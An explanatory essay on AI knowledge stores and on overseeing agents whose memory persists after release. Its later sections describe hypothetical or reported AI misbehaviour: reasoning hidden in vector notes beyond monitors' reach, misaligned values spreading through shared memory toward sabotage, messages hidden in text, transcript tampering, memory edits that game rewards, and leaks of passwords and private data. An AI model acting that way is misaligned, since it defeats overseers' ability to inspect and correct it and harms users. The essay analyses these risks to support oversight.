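Scale is probably not the main obstacle. Drexler notes that Google's translation service already processed over 30 trillion words a year, about 100 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on. He also notes that the online retailer Alibaba searched a billion items by similarity, using vectors of 160 numbers. He sees no sharp line between QNRs and systems already in use. Co-LMLM, for instance, finds its entries by vectors, though the entries are short texts with no links between them.

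### Sources attached to each item

Drexler returned to the idea in *Large Knowledge Models*, an essay updated in July 2025. (Chen's 2023 proposal has almost the same name but centres on symbolic reasoning.) A large knowledge model would be a store of vector-based items that AI systems compile from public information and keep refining. A language model would read from it much as it now reads retrieved passages, but without having to work out the meaning of a text each time. Drexler argues that turning knowledge back into text at every step also loses its finer points, because words are too coarse to express them.

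The essay adds provenance to the earlier proposal. Each item in the store is a separate object that can include its sources and a record of how a program derived it. Developers could add, remove and update items without retraining a model. Programs would weigh conflicting claims by their provenance and by whether independent kinds of evidence agree. Drexler expects several competing stores, some of them private, rather than one authoritative store. Each would record who claims what and on what evidence, so its builders would not need to settle every dispute.

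Provenance would help a reader a good deal, since the source documents are in ordinary language. If an item has one source, an auditor can translate the item and compare the result with the document. But the store is supposed to be valuable because it synthesizes many sources, and an auditor checking an item that draws on forty papers would have to go back to all forty. Provenance also records where content came from, not what the vectors now contain. If the network encoded study 1 incorrectly, the item's reference to study 1 would still be correct.

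### Why such a store might make AI safer

Many AI safety researchers worry about systems whose knowledge and goals nobody can inspect or change. Drexler argues that a QNR store would help, and the argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The parts of an entry have separable meanings, so a person can understand an entry by understanding its parts and links.
2. Capable systems rely on the store for what they know.
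3. Therefore people can inspect and correct what those systems act on, independently of what each system learned from its own training and rewards.

The store would include knowledge of people's values. Systems could use law, history, fiction and arguments about ethics to build a model of what people care about and where they disagree. An agent planning an action could consult this model to predict how people would react. If the model was wrong, people could revise it in one place for every agent that used it.

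Drexler concedes that the store may be hard to read. Some entries might follow ordinary language closely, and others might at least permit a diagram or a rough explanation. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could recognise an entry's topic, such as stars or molecules, but not understand most of its content. The hospital could then tell that an entry concerns drug A and enzyme E, but not whether the drug speeds the enzyme up or slows it down.

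### Do the parts have meanings of their own?

Drexler expects separable meanings because the format encourages them. A network that has to spread a description over many small pieces may tend to put the drug in one node and the dose in another, and developers could strengthen this tendency in training. But the format doesn't guarantee separation. The network could store part of the information about the dose in the vector for drug A, or spread one idea over two nodes so that neither makes sense alone, and still convert sentences into the format and back correctly.

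According to *Large Knowledge Models*, the vectors inside language models typically contain a thousand numbers or more. At 16 bits per number, a thousand numbers take up 16,000 bits. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a vector of that length could in principle hold as much information as a thousand words. A label such as "inhibits" would account for one of them. Networks do not use their vectors this efficiently, but a vector can still contain more than a one-word label conveys. Suggestive labels already mislead people who read triples, and labels on vectors would leave out more.

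Drexler mentions a design that would make the store easier for people to read, although he offers it as a way to save space. The store could use a fixed list of vectors and record only each vector's number in that list. Auditors could then study each vector in the list once and reuse what they learned. The store would lose some of the fine detail that makes vectors attractive.

A translator can often recover a passage of a sentence or two almost word for word from its embedding. It guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target and corrects the guess, repeating this until the two embeddings almost match. This is encouraging for auditors, but it also means that storing text as embeddings can't be relied on to keep it private. Longer texts are harder to recover because the same number of values has to hold more information.

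The method works because there was a text to find. An entry that a program derived by combining vectors may not match any text, and the search will then return the nearest sentence it can find, which may look sensible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders are a better guide to such entries, because they describe a network's internal states, which also need not correspond to any sentence. The autoencoders' descriptions were more reliable about themes than about specifics. A translator with the same weakness would be good at identifying which of the hospital's entries concern drug interactions, but bad at determining which drugs interact.

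The links might make up for some of this. If the vector for enzyme E is hard to interpret but has links to twenty drugs, a pharmacist might work out from those drugs which enzyme it represents. This is only a plausible guess, because experiments on graphs have mostly measured other things. Researchers already attach embeddings to the nodes of ordinary graph databases and find that this can help programs classify nodes and predict missing links. Those tests measure the programs' accuracy, not whether people understand the graph better. Even relations in plain English were a poor replacement for the original passages in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A direct test would plant errors in a vector store and count how many of them people find with and without the links.

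Loose matching also weakens one of the best features of a graph. When a program runs an exact query over triples, the entries either match or they do not, and removing one shows whether the answer depended on it. With vectors, every match has a degree. If a chain needs $n$ matches with similarities $s_1, \dots, s_n$ between 0 and 1, a program might score the whole chain as

$$S = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n.$$

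Five matches of 0.9 multiply to a score of 0.59. A reader can see each number, but has to judge whether a similarity of 0.9 between "inhibits" and an unnamed neighbouring concept is close enough to rely on when a patient's safety is at stake.

Some supporters of the proposal make the more modest claim that a store would at least be easier to search than a network. They expect the difficulty of finding one belief in a network's weights to grow roughly in proportion to how much the network has learned, and the difficulty of understanding one concept in a store to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts. For a billion items, that would mean about a billion steps in the network and about thirty in the store. These growth rates are guesses. An index can find one entry among a billion in about thirty comparisons, but a vector gets its meaning from its position relative to other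 vectors, so understanding the entry may require examining many of its neighbours.

### Meanings that drift

A vector has meaning only within the network that produced it, or within one trained to be compatible with it. Systems that use a store for years will be retrained or replaced, and the vectors they produce may change. A word in an old document, by contrast, keeps its spelling, and a reader can look up what it meant at the time.

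There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a system uses only the similarity between a query $q$ and an entry $d$, measured by $q^\top d$. If a different training run rotates every vector by the same rotation $R$, nothing the system does will change, because

$$(Rq)^\top (Rd) = q^\top R^\top R\, d = q^\top d.$$

Training therefore does not favor one set of coordinates over another. This becomes a problem when a new network reads old entries. Suppose the old network represented "inhibits" as $(1, 0)$ and "activates" as $(0, 1)$, and the new one rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that "inhibits" is now $(0, 1)$. An old entry with the vector $(0, 1)$, which recorded that a drug activates an enzyme, now matches "inhibits". The entry and its provenance are unchanged, so comparing two versions of the store would not reveal the error.

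A pure rotation is easy to repair. Developers can keep a set of reference entries whose meaning they know, see where the new network puts them, calculate $R$ and convert the whole store. Real retraining is harder to correct for, because a better network may split one old concept into three or merge two that turned out to be the same, and a rotation can't do either. Co-LMLM's index already has a version of this problem.

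Readers of Drexler's proposal have noted that his short accounts of it do not discuss drift. They also note that drift is normal in other systems. Natural languages adapt as knowledge grows, and the patterns of activity that represent things in mice's brains shift over time. Some drift is improvement, so preventing it altogether would be a mistake. Developers could freeze the network that writes and reads the vectors, as the earlier LMLM does with its embedding model, and accept that the store's concepts will become outdated. They could also retranslate everything from the source texts whenever the network changes, but that is expensive and loses any synthesis that exists only as vectors. Several competing stores would also need a shared standard or a way to translate between their vectors.

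### Would capable systems rely on the store?

The best-known objection to the proposal, called "conservation of computation", came up when Drexler presented it to the AI safety community in 2022. The objection assumes that a powerful learning algorithm, left to itself, would represent the world in complicated ways that no simple graph can capture. If developers force the algorithm to keep its knowledge in a graph of understandable pieces and it loses no abilities, the complicated processing must still be happening somewhere, probably in the parts of the system they left unconstrained, such as the network that reads the graph and decides what to do. Developers who try to prevent this are working against the search process that produces the system's abilities, and they are less likely to succeed as that process becomes stronger. The objector still thought the proposal was useful for understanding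 an AI's knowledge in general terms, but didn't think it offered detailed guarantees.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answers that he does not understand the phrase, but that the way developers distribute computation, information and capacity affects where knowledge ends up. He rejects the assumption of one agent with one learning algorithm. Driving, housework and managing a factory are different skills, and none of them teaches a system quantum physics. Developers could give each system about as much capacity as its task needs, let it call on outside services for hard problems, and keep broad knowledge in a shared store. Opaque networks would still handle skills such as driving or fluent conversation.

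A rough calculation supports part of this reply. *KARLA* cites an estimate of 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, by which a driving system with a billion weights could memorise 2 billion bits. A store of a billion vectors at 16,000 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, 8,000 times as much. A small system could not copy such a store even if training encouraged it to, so it would have to look up most facts.

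But the reply depends on developers choosing small, specialised systems. Most of the agents in the experiments described so far run on general-purpose language models, which can often answer without the store. Developers could enforce reliance more strictly by training a new agent from scratch to learn about the world only through a model people have already checked, never from raw data. They cannot simply convert an existing language model into such an agent, for the same reason that LMLMs need their own training.

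Limiting the agents' capacity also leaves the store's own vectors unconstrained. If training rewards a group of systems for their joint performance, and they need to share something that words are too coarse to express, the vectors are an obvious place to put it. A store of triples has no vectors to use this way, but it would improve the systems' performance less. Co-LMLM lost accuracy when it had to put its queries into words, which is limited evidence that the pressure the objection describes is real.

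Drexler notes that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because developers can train a network on the store's contents for everyday use. This makes the premise easier to satisfy but less useful. If someone corrects the entry about drug A, a system trained on the old entry will keep using it until developers retrain the system.

### Correcting what nobody can fully read

Even if capable systems do rely on the store, the hospital will find some corrections much easier than others. To delete an entry, a curator only needs to know that it is bad, for example because it came from study 1. Changing an entry is harder. The curator can edit a triple directly by replacing "drug B" with "drug D", but if the entry is stored as vectors, the curator has to write a sentence and trust a network to convert it into vectors that capture the intended meaning and nothing else. Using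 a second network to translate the vectors back into English is a weak check if the two were trained together, because they may share the same errors.

Other AI systems could act as interpreters. In the same collection of comments, Drexler agrees that people may not be able to interpret even messages in ordinary words, but he expects that capable systems could explain one another's messages, whether in words or vectors. He thinks this is worth pursuing but that it would be "unwise to rely on it". The hospital could reduce the risk by having two interpreters from different developers translate the same entry and sending any disagreement to a pharmacist, though two systems that learned from similar data might make the same mistake.

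If the store describes what people want and an agent consults it to decide what to do, an agent with permission to edit the store can change its own goals. Sympathetic readers of the proposal have raised this problem and have no answer to it. A small change in a vector would be much harder to spot than a changed sentence. Those readers also worry that a rich shared store would speed up the development of autonomous agents as well as the safer services Drexler has in mind. Another of their worries is that one company might build the store for its own products and keep it private. An open version, perhaps attached to Wikipedia's articles, would let outsiders inspect it. But new vectors fit in badly when volunteers add them one at a time, so an open project would need more central management than Wikipedia has.

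### Stores that keep their symbols

Other researchers would keep every entry in a form that people can read and accept the limits that come with it. The most complete example is Cyc, which Lenat and Marcus would pair with language models. Writing everything by hand takes a lot of work, and much of what people know does not fit comfortably into logic. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that ultimately demonstrated the need for frameworks beyond logic alone, though he never managed to use it.

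Few others have managed to use it either. Chaudhri and colleagues blame this partly on licensing, because the open version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the whole. They propose a permissively licensed successor, run by a nonprofit foundation, with modules that programmers could install as easily as any other software package. They define a knowledge resource as knowledge that people can examine and verify, which may take the form of logical rules, causal models or even unambiguous English. Each piece would come with its provenance and the context in which it holds.

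They want a language more expressive than triples. For example, Wikidata records that Stokes' theorem is a generalisation of Green's theorem, but the relation "generalization of" does not specify how. The proof language Lean can express this properly, but few people outside formal logic find it easy to use. A richer language can therefore make an entry more exact for a program but harder to read for the experts who ought to check it. Rules also have to handle ambiguity that people barely notice, such as the different senses of "contains" in "a bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol".

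Chaudhri and colleagues would have language models draft most of the entries, which would remove much of the labour that Cyc required. People would still define what the knowledge is for and check what the models produce, and the workshop considered this human work indispensable. People who can do it may also be the scarcest resource, because universities are offering fewer posts in knowledge representation and the field attracts fewer students. There is also still no easy way to convert knowledge from one logical language to another, as there is with image formats, so an early choice of language could bind everyone who builds on it. Readable symbols can therefore have compatibility problems just as drifting vectors do, although people can read the knowledge that fails to translate.

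Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would use a readable store as a dictionary for an unreadable one. In *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems?*, he suggests paying Cyc's owner to release it, though he too doubts that Cyc itself leads to human-level AI. His later proposal, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, allows for any large, well-labelled store. Future AI systems will probably learn a huge unlabelled model of the world, and a tool for inspecting it will need a human-readable counterpart. A program would match entries in the readable store with variables inside the network. Byrnes expects the matches to be fuzzy, with several entries corresponding to several variables.

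This takes far less work than making the AI system itself run on symbols, but the benefits are correspondingly smaller. The system still uses its own representations, so correcting the dictionary doesn't change how the system works. The dictionary also lacks words for anything people have never thought of, which may be what an auditor most needs to know about. Critics of the Cyc purchase doubted that it was worth the money. One estimated the price at about $25 million, based on a guess at the company's revenue, and argued that researchers could do better by spending that money on extracting a knowledge graph from existing language models. Such a graph would be cheaper and broader, but it would also inherit the models' errors.

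### Letting a program find the symbols

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to avoid writing the symbols by hand. In the *Research Agenda* of September 2025, Ruthenis proposes a process that takes in a large body of data and produces a separate, readable model of the world, without an agent attached. Ruthenis expects understanding the model to be about as hard as learning a vast codebase and new physics from a textbook at the same time. People could then use it to work on problems such as AI alignment.

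The idea rests on compression. People understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, as when they describe a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world itself has such a layered structure, and argues that the shortest complete description of the data would have to exploit it, because it would state each shared pattern only once. To keep the description readable, the process would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. If $\ell$ is a set of definitions written in Python and $w$ is a model of the world written with the help of those definitions, the process looks for

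$$\min_{\ell,\, w}\; |\ell| + |w| \quad \text{such that running } w \text{ reproduces the data.}$$

The definitions may introduce concepts nobody has thought of, but the shortest way to introduce them should be a chain of small steps from ordinary Python, which a person could follow. Ruthenis argues that this rules out a neural network as the answer, because the description would have to list all its weights.

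That last step looks weak, because some existing compression programs start with an untrained network and train it on the text as they unpack it, so they don't need to store the weights. A description of this kind can be short and its Python code readable, but the network that makes the predictions is as opaque as any other. Ruthenis would need a rule other than length to exclude such descriptions. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the shortest program is often not the clearest, but treats this as a practical nuisance to deal with later.

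One commenter on the agenda argued that there is always more to learn about the world, including the mathematics of wrinkles in shirts, and that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one thing and ignore another. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, and that a good model would store basic concepts and combine them when needed, as a person can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored one. Another commenter, a researcher in program induction (inferring programs from data), thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem, and could not see what advantage Ruthenis had over people who had worked on it for decades.

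Another commenter pointed out that much of the world's data comes from people and other agents, so a model that compresses it well must in effect simulate them. Some of the simulated agents might try to manipulate whoever reads the results. Ruthenis's most direct answer is to leave agents out of the data and model only physics or biology. The hospital could still use such a model to learn what drug A does to enzyme E, but not how doctors would respond to a warning about the drug. A system built this way would also lack the knowledge of human values that Drexler's store is supposed to supply.

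Ruthenis hopes to finish in three to five years and expects to need less than ten. When the agenda appeared, the theory was well developed for the first of its three subproblems, learning an abstraction from examples of its parts. The second, recognising a familiar abstraction in new data, had no formal statement yet. Work on the third, dividing raw data into suitable examples, had barely begun.

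## What does oversight need when agents write their own memory?

The stores that Drexler and Ruthenis propose do not exist yet, but AI agents already keep notes that change how they act later. This is a problem for safety testing. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so the test results describe what people use until the next version comes out. Once a system keeps what it learns after release, people rely on a version that nobody has tested.

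Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights while it works. It passes its tests, partly because it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to refusals, and most of them have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even without an attack. The essay treats memory in an external store as a separate and easier case, because someone can delete a harmful document.

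A store can change how a system behaves even when its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by an internal state $z$, which includes its memories as well as its weights. The probability of a reply $y$ to an input $x$ is $p(y \mid z, x)$. If $z$ is the same at the start of every session, a test result holds for every user. If the system keeps notes, $z$ depends on everything it has written. If the fictional hospital gives one copy of an assistant to its pharmacy and another to its surgeons, the two copies may answer the same question differently after a month. Their answers also influence what people ask next, so small differences can grow.

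### Legible, bounded and shared memories

The 2026 forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* covers agents that keep learning after release. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, classifies what they learn in three ways. An update is legible if people can read it and inscrutable if they cannot. It is bounded if the agent can move only a limited distance from the version developers tested. It may also belong to one copy of an agent or be shared by many. All three are matters of degree, and the risks are greatest when many copies share updates that are inscrutable and unbounded.

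| Form of memory | Can people read it? | How far can the agent move from the tested version? | Who shares it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Yes, if they have time | As far as reading text can take the model; removing the files restores the tested version | Every agent with access to the files |
| Knowledge graph | Yes, except for embeddings used in searches | As with text files | Often a whole organisation |
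| Vector memory | Mostly not, though some vectors correspond to a known text | Removing the vectors restores the tested version, but their effects are harder to predict | One copy or many |
| Weight updates | Not with present tools | Any distance, unless the developer limits it | One user, if each has a separate add-on, or everyone |

A memory's effects can be limited even if people can't read its contents. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares ways of adding knowledge to a model in use. One is to train adapters, small sets of extra weights that act on every input. Another is to freeze the rest of the network and write only to a lookup table, much like Engram, that the model searches by its last few tokens.

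If each update shifts the model's other behaviour by one unit, a hundred updates shift it by 100 units when they all act in the same direction, about 10 when their directions are unrelated, and almost none when they cancel out. In the experiments, the table's side effects largely cancelled out, while those of the adapters accumulated. But the table learned hard material less well, scoring 13 out of 64 on one task where the adapters scored 31 or 32, and new material interfered with old. Because the table's contents are vectors, an auditor might know that the model's other behaviour had changed little without knowing what the model had learned.

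Memories in weights are also harder to manage because they have no separate entries. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) tries to give them controls like those in external stores, so that some persist while others expire or are replaced by newer ones. According to the paper, this is the first known attempt.

### A warning from the UK AI Security Institute

Most agents still keep their memories as text, which makes them easier to oversee. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, examines how long this and similar advantages will last. It draws on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, developers might replace text memories with vectors, or let models keep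 updating their weights between sessions. Auditors would then have to inspect a network's internal numbers, and the report finds that methods for doing so are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

These findings are forecasts that rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. The experts disagreed about some important points, including whether models that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor describes present oversight as fairly good, since people can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves. But this may depend on features that developers have no particular plan to keep. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers do not routinely track many of these features, so they could lose one without noticing.

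### How much can a system work out unseen?

Text memory limits how much reasoning a system can do without producing readable text. A standard language model does a limited number of calculation steps for each token, so it normally has to write out long reasoning in words that a person or monitoring program can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a measure of how much reasoning can go unseen, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that does not pass through anything readable.

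Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked out a version that researchers can calculate from a model's design before anyone trains it. For a standard model with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big),$$

where the brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. If a model has 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens, $D$ is $60 \times (52 + 20 + 17)$, or 5,340. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

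Suppose this model works through 1,000 sessions, each building on a note from the one before. The depth stays at 5,340 if the notes are text, because every chain of steps ends where it passes through words. If the notes are vectors, the chain continues from session to session and reaches about 5.3 million steps. At the hospital, an agent might develop a plan to save time by skipping interaction checks. It would have to write out any part of the plan that it wanted to carry over in text notes, but with vector notes it could develop the plan for weeks without leaving anything a reviewer could read.

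The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a system could do, not how much it does. A chain of vector notes about patients' room numbers would raise the depth as much as a chain of notes about a plan. Redwood is less worried about memory that passes slowly from session to session than about a model that feeds its hidden states directly back into itself at every step.

A low score can also be misleading. Text counts as readable even if training has gradually turned it into gibberish, and ordinary weight updates between sessions do not affect the score. A system that learned through nightly training could therefore have a low score even though nobody could read what it had learned. But a company could not lower its score just by converting vectors into English-looking notes. Redwood does not count text as readable if developers train a model to use it as a code for hidden states, as they might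 with a version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders.

### Could goals spread through a shared store?

Agents that share a store may pass on attitudes as well as facts. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. This usually has no effect, but sometimes the model leaves a note, in a memory that people cannot read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Some of those copies add notes of their own. An attitude that was rare at release could become common, and eventually strong enough to motivate sabotage.

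The argument depends on selection. Long-term aims are more likely to end up in the store because a copy that has them has a reason to influence later copies, while a copy that cares only about its current task has little reason to do so. Many long-term aims are dangerous.

The forum series describes two other ways an agent's goals could change. The agent may work in a setting that rewards the wrong behaviour, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time. It may also reflect on its goals, as when an agent that is supposed to be both helpful and harmless faces a case where the two conflict and decides that one matters more. An agent with a memory can apply that conclusion to later cases instead of losing it when the conversation ends, and if copies of the agent share the store, they can all adopt it.

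Sharing a memory store also makes rare events matter more. Suppose an agent writes a harmful note in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. Testers who run 500 sessions before release have about a 5% chance of seeing one. If many copies then run 50,000 sessions in total with a shared store, the store has over a 99% chance of receiving at least one such note. With separate stores, each note would affect only one copy.

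The series' examples are indirect. Some chatbots have taken on what users call "spiral personas" and persuaded people to post prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats, so the personas spread through people rather than a shared memory. Coding agents that work on one task and read the same instruction file have a more direct channel, but the series reports no harmful goals spreading through it. When Redwood made its argument in 2025, it called the risk speculative, with no clear examples and no clear idea of which kind of memory would spread the goals. Later copies might also ignore or reject such a note, especially if developers find better ways to train a stable character into their models.

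Storing memories as text makes such a spread easier to notice, but also makes the memories easier to copy. If everything an agent has learned since release is in a few files, the agent could copy them and start another agent that behaves the same way, without stealing the model's weights. Even so, the forum series describes opaque shared memories as the greater danger.

### How behaviour changes as memories accumulate

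There is better evidence that ordinary, harmless memories can make an agent less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues first ran an email assistant on 20 months of messages from the energy company Enron. Violations, such as leaks of private information, added up over time whether or not the assistant had a memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

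To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze copies of an assistant's store at regular intervals and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. Let $U(x, \ell)$ be 1 if three things are true after $\ell$ earlier tasks: the reply to request $x$ is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content comes from the store. Otherwise it is 0. For a set of requests $T$, the rate of violations due to memory is

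$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U(x, \ell).$$

The researchers tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office. The rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 with designs that search an agent's whole history by meaning, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 with a design that keeps only recent exchanges. Shuffling the earlier tasks did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. The rates are a poor guide to normal use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same trend.

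In one failure, two authorised emails offered severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The assistant wrote in its summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. A reviewer could have read both emails and the summary without noticing anything dangerous, because the harm appeared only when someone asked that question.

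Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each agent's memory held its own note on how to do a routine job, and following the note without care would expose passwords. With no other memories, none of the seven combinations of agent program and language model exposed any. After the researchers added 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about unrelated work, the agents exposed passwords in 10% to 35% of the tasks. With only 20 tasks, the differences between models mean little, but all seven rates rose from zero. No agent pointed out the danger.

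The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about configurations and services make handling passwords seem normal. They did not test these explanations separately. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that repeated rewriting made GPT-5.4's notes on puzzles harmful, also padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens. Accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points, which is a reason to doubt that length alone is enough to cause the problem. Yet all seven published memory systems they tested lost some of their early gains in at least one setting. Four strong models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then declined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up scoring lower than it did without notes. Those tests measured usefulness rather than safety, but a developer who tested an agent only with an empty memory would miss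 both kinds of decline.

### Who should be able to change a memory?

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes four principles for episodic memory, an agent's record of events it took part in. People should be able to interpret the memories, users should be able to add and delete them, developers should keep them detachable from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit them.

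A detachable memory makes the other principles easier to follow. It also lets developers withhold an agent's history from the agent, for example so that it cannot learn when safety audits usually take place. This works because the history is not public, whereas an agent with internet access can find most public facts even if developers kept them out of its training data.

To keep the record accurate, DeChant would stop agents from editing their memories. If an agent's reward depends on its own report of its work, changing the memory might be easier than doing the work better. DeChant recognises some tension between this rule and letting users add and delete memories. At the hospital, a manager who can delete any memory can delete the evidence of a mistake.

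The rule against editing also conflicts with most current systems, which constantly merge and replace entries. The hospital could avoid this conflict by keeping two stores. A program would record what the agent did in a log that neither the agent nor ordinary staff could change, and the agent would keep separate working notes that it could rewrite freely. A bad rewrite of the notes would then leave the evidence intact. Zhang and colleagues found that original records often worked about as well as rewritten lessons, so the agent may be able to use the log as well. However, the log would keep growing, and it would hold a second copy of private information that the hospital would need a separate procedure to erase.

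### The case for text, and for denser memory

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep memories as text where possible. A monitoring program can then review what an agent has retained as well as what it is doing. The program can also filter the memories, because after release an agent may learn dangerous facts that its developers had filtered out of the training data.

Developers have good reasons to want something denser. DeChant points out that raw records, especially video, would be too large to search easily, and that an agent can't reread years of its history before every action. Text also loses detail, which is probably part of why Co-LMLM's accuracy fell when it had to put its queries into words. The forum series quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI system could not invent new fields of knowledge just by reading its notes, because language models cope badly with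 many interrelated ideas absent from their training. If Byrnes is right, text may be enough for an agent to learn how an office works, but not for it to do decades of original research.

According to the series, text may be enough to automate most office jobs. The series expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with opaque and unbounded updates to the public, but it expects freely available agents of this kind to appear, which would put pressure on companies that hold back. A company could also keep a learning agent for internal use and regularly release frozen copies after testing them, but its own staff would then be working with an untested version.

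People may not understand an agent's memory even when it is written in text. Redwood warns that a model may easily hide messages in ordinary sentences, and that there may be far more notes than anyone can read. It therefore proposes safeguards such as using several separate stores instead of one shared store, running some copies of the agent without memory, and occasionally resetting the memory. Each would slow the spread of a harmful note, but the agents would also lose useful experience.

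### Logs, tests and disclosure

An investigator needs to know what an agent had in memory when something went wrong, so a system should log reads as well as writes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing agent memories may not support this kind of investigation. It also cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A patient, for example, might report harm months after it happened, when the system may already have deleted the relevant versions of the agent's memory.

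A company that has to report an incident may have little time to investigate it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies 10 days to report a death and 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. Redwood notes that models involved in a 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had been motivated to tamper with their transcripts.

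Rollback can return a store to an earlier version, but developers first have to notice that something has changed. Oxford Martin AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to test it again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose the hospital asks its assistant 1,000 fixed questions each month and orders a full review if more than 1% of the answers change. If five of the questions concern patients' privacy, the assistant could start giving unsafe answers to all five and stay within the limit. The hospital would need a separate, stricter limit for each serious danger.

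Tests also need realistic memories. Developers can generate artificial stores as large as real ones, but Redwood doubts that these can reproduce months of use, in which each memory influences what the agent writes next. If users agree to share copies of their stores, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method is a practical alternative. Testers freeze each copy, ask fixed questions and compare the answers with those of the same model without memory. Because the copy is frozen, the agent in use learns nothing from the test.

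Testing every user's copy of a system after every change would cost far too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many simulated histories before release to see which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, then using the results to forecast how particular copies will develop. They acknowledge that such forecasts may have fundamental limits, like forecasts for other systems with feedback loops.

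Outsiders need to know what kind of memory a system has to judge whether any of these measures suit it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable general-purpose models, including internal prototypes. Ideally, they would also disclose whether agents share memories as vectors, which the depth figure may not reveal. Independent evaluators could check these reports without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. Companies would still have to reveal some trade secrets, which Redwood argues the public interest justifies.
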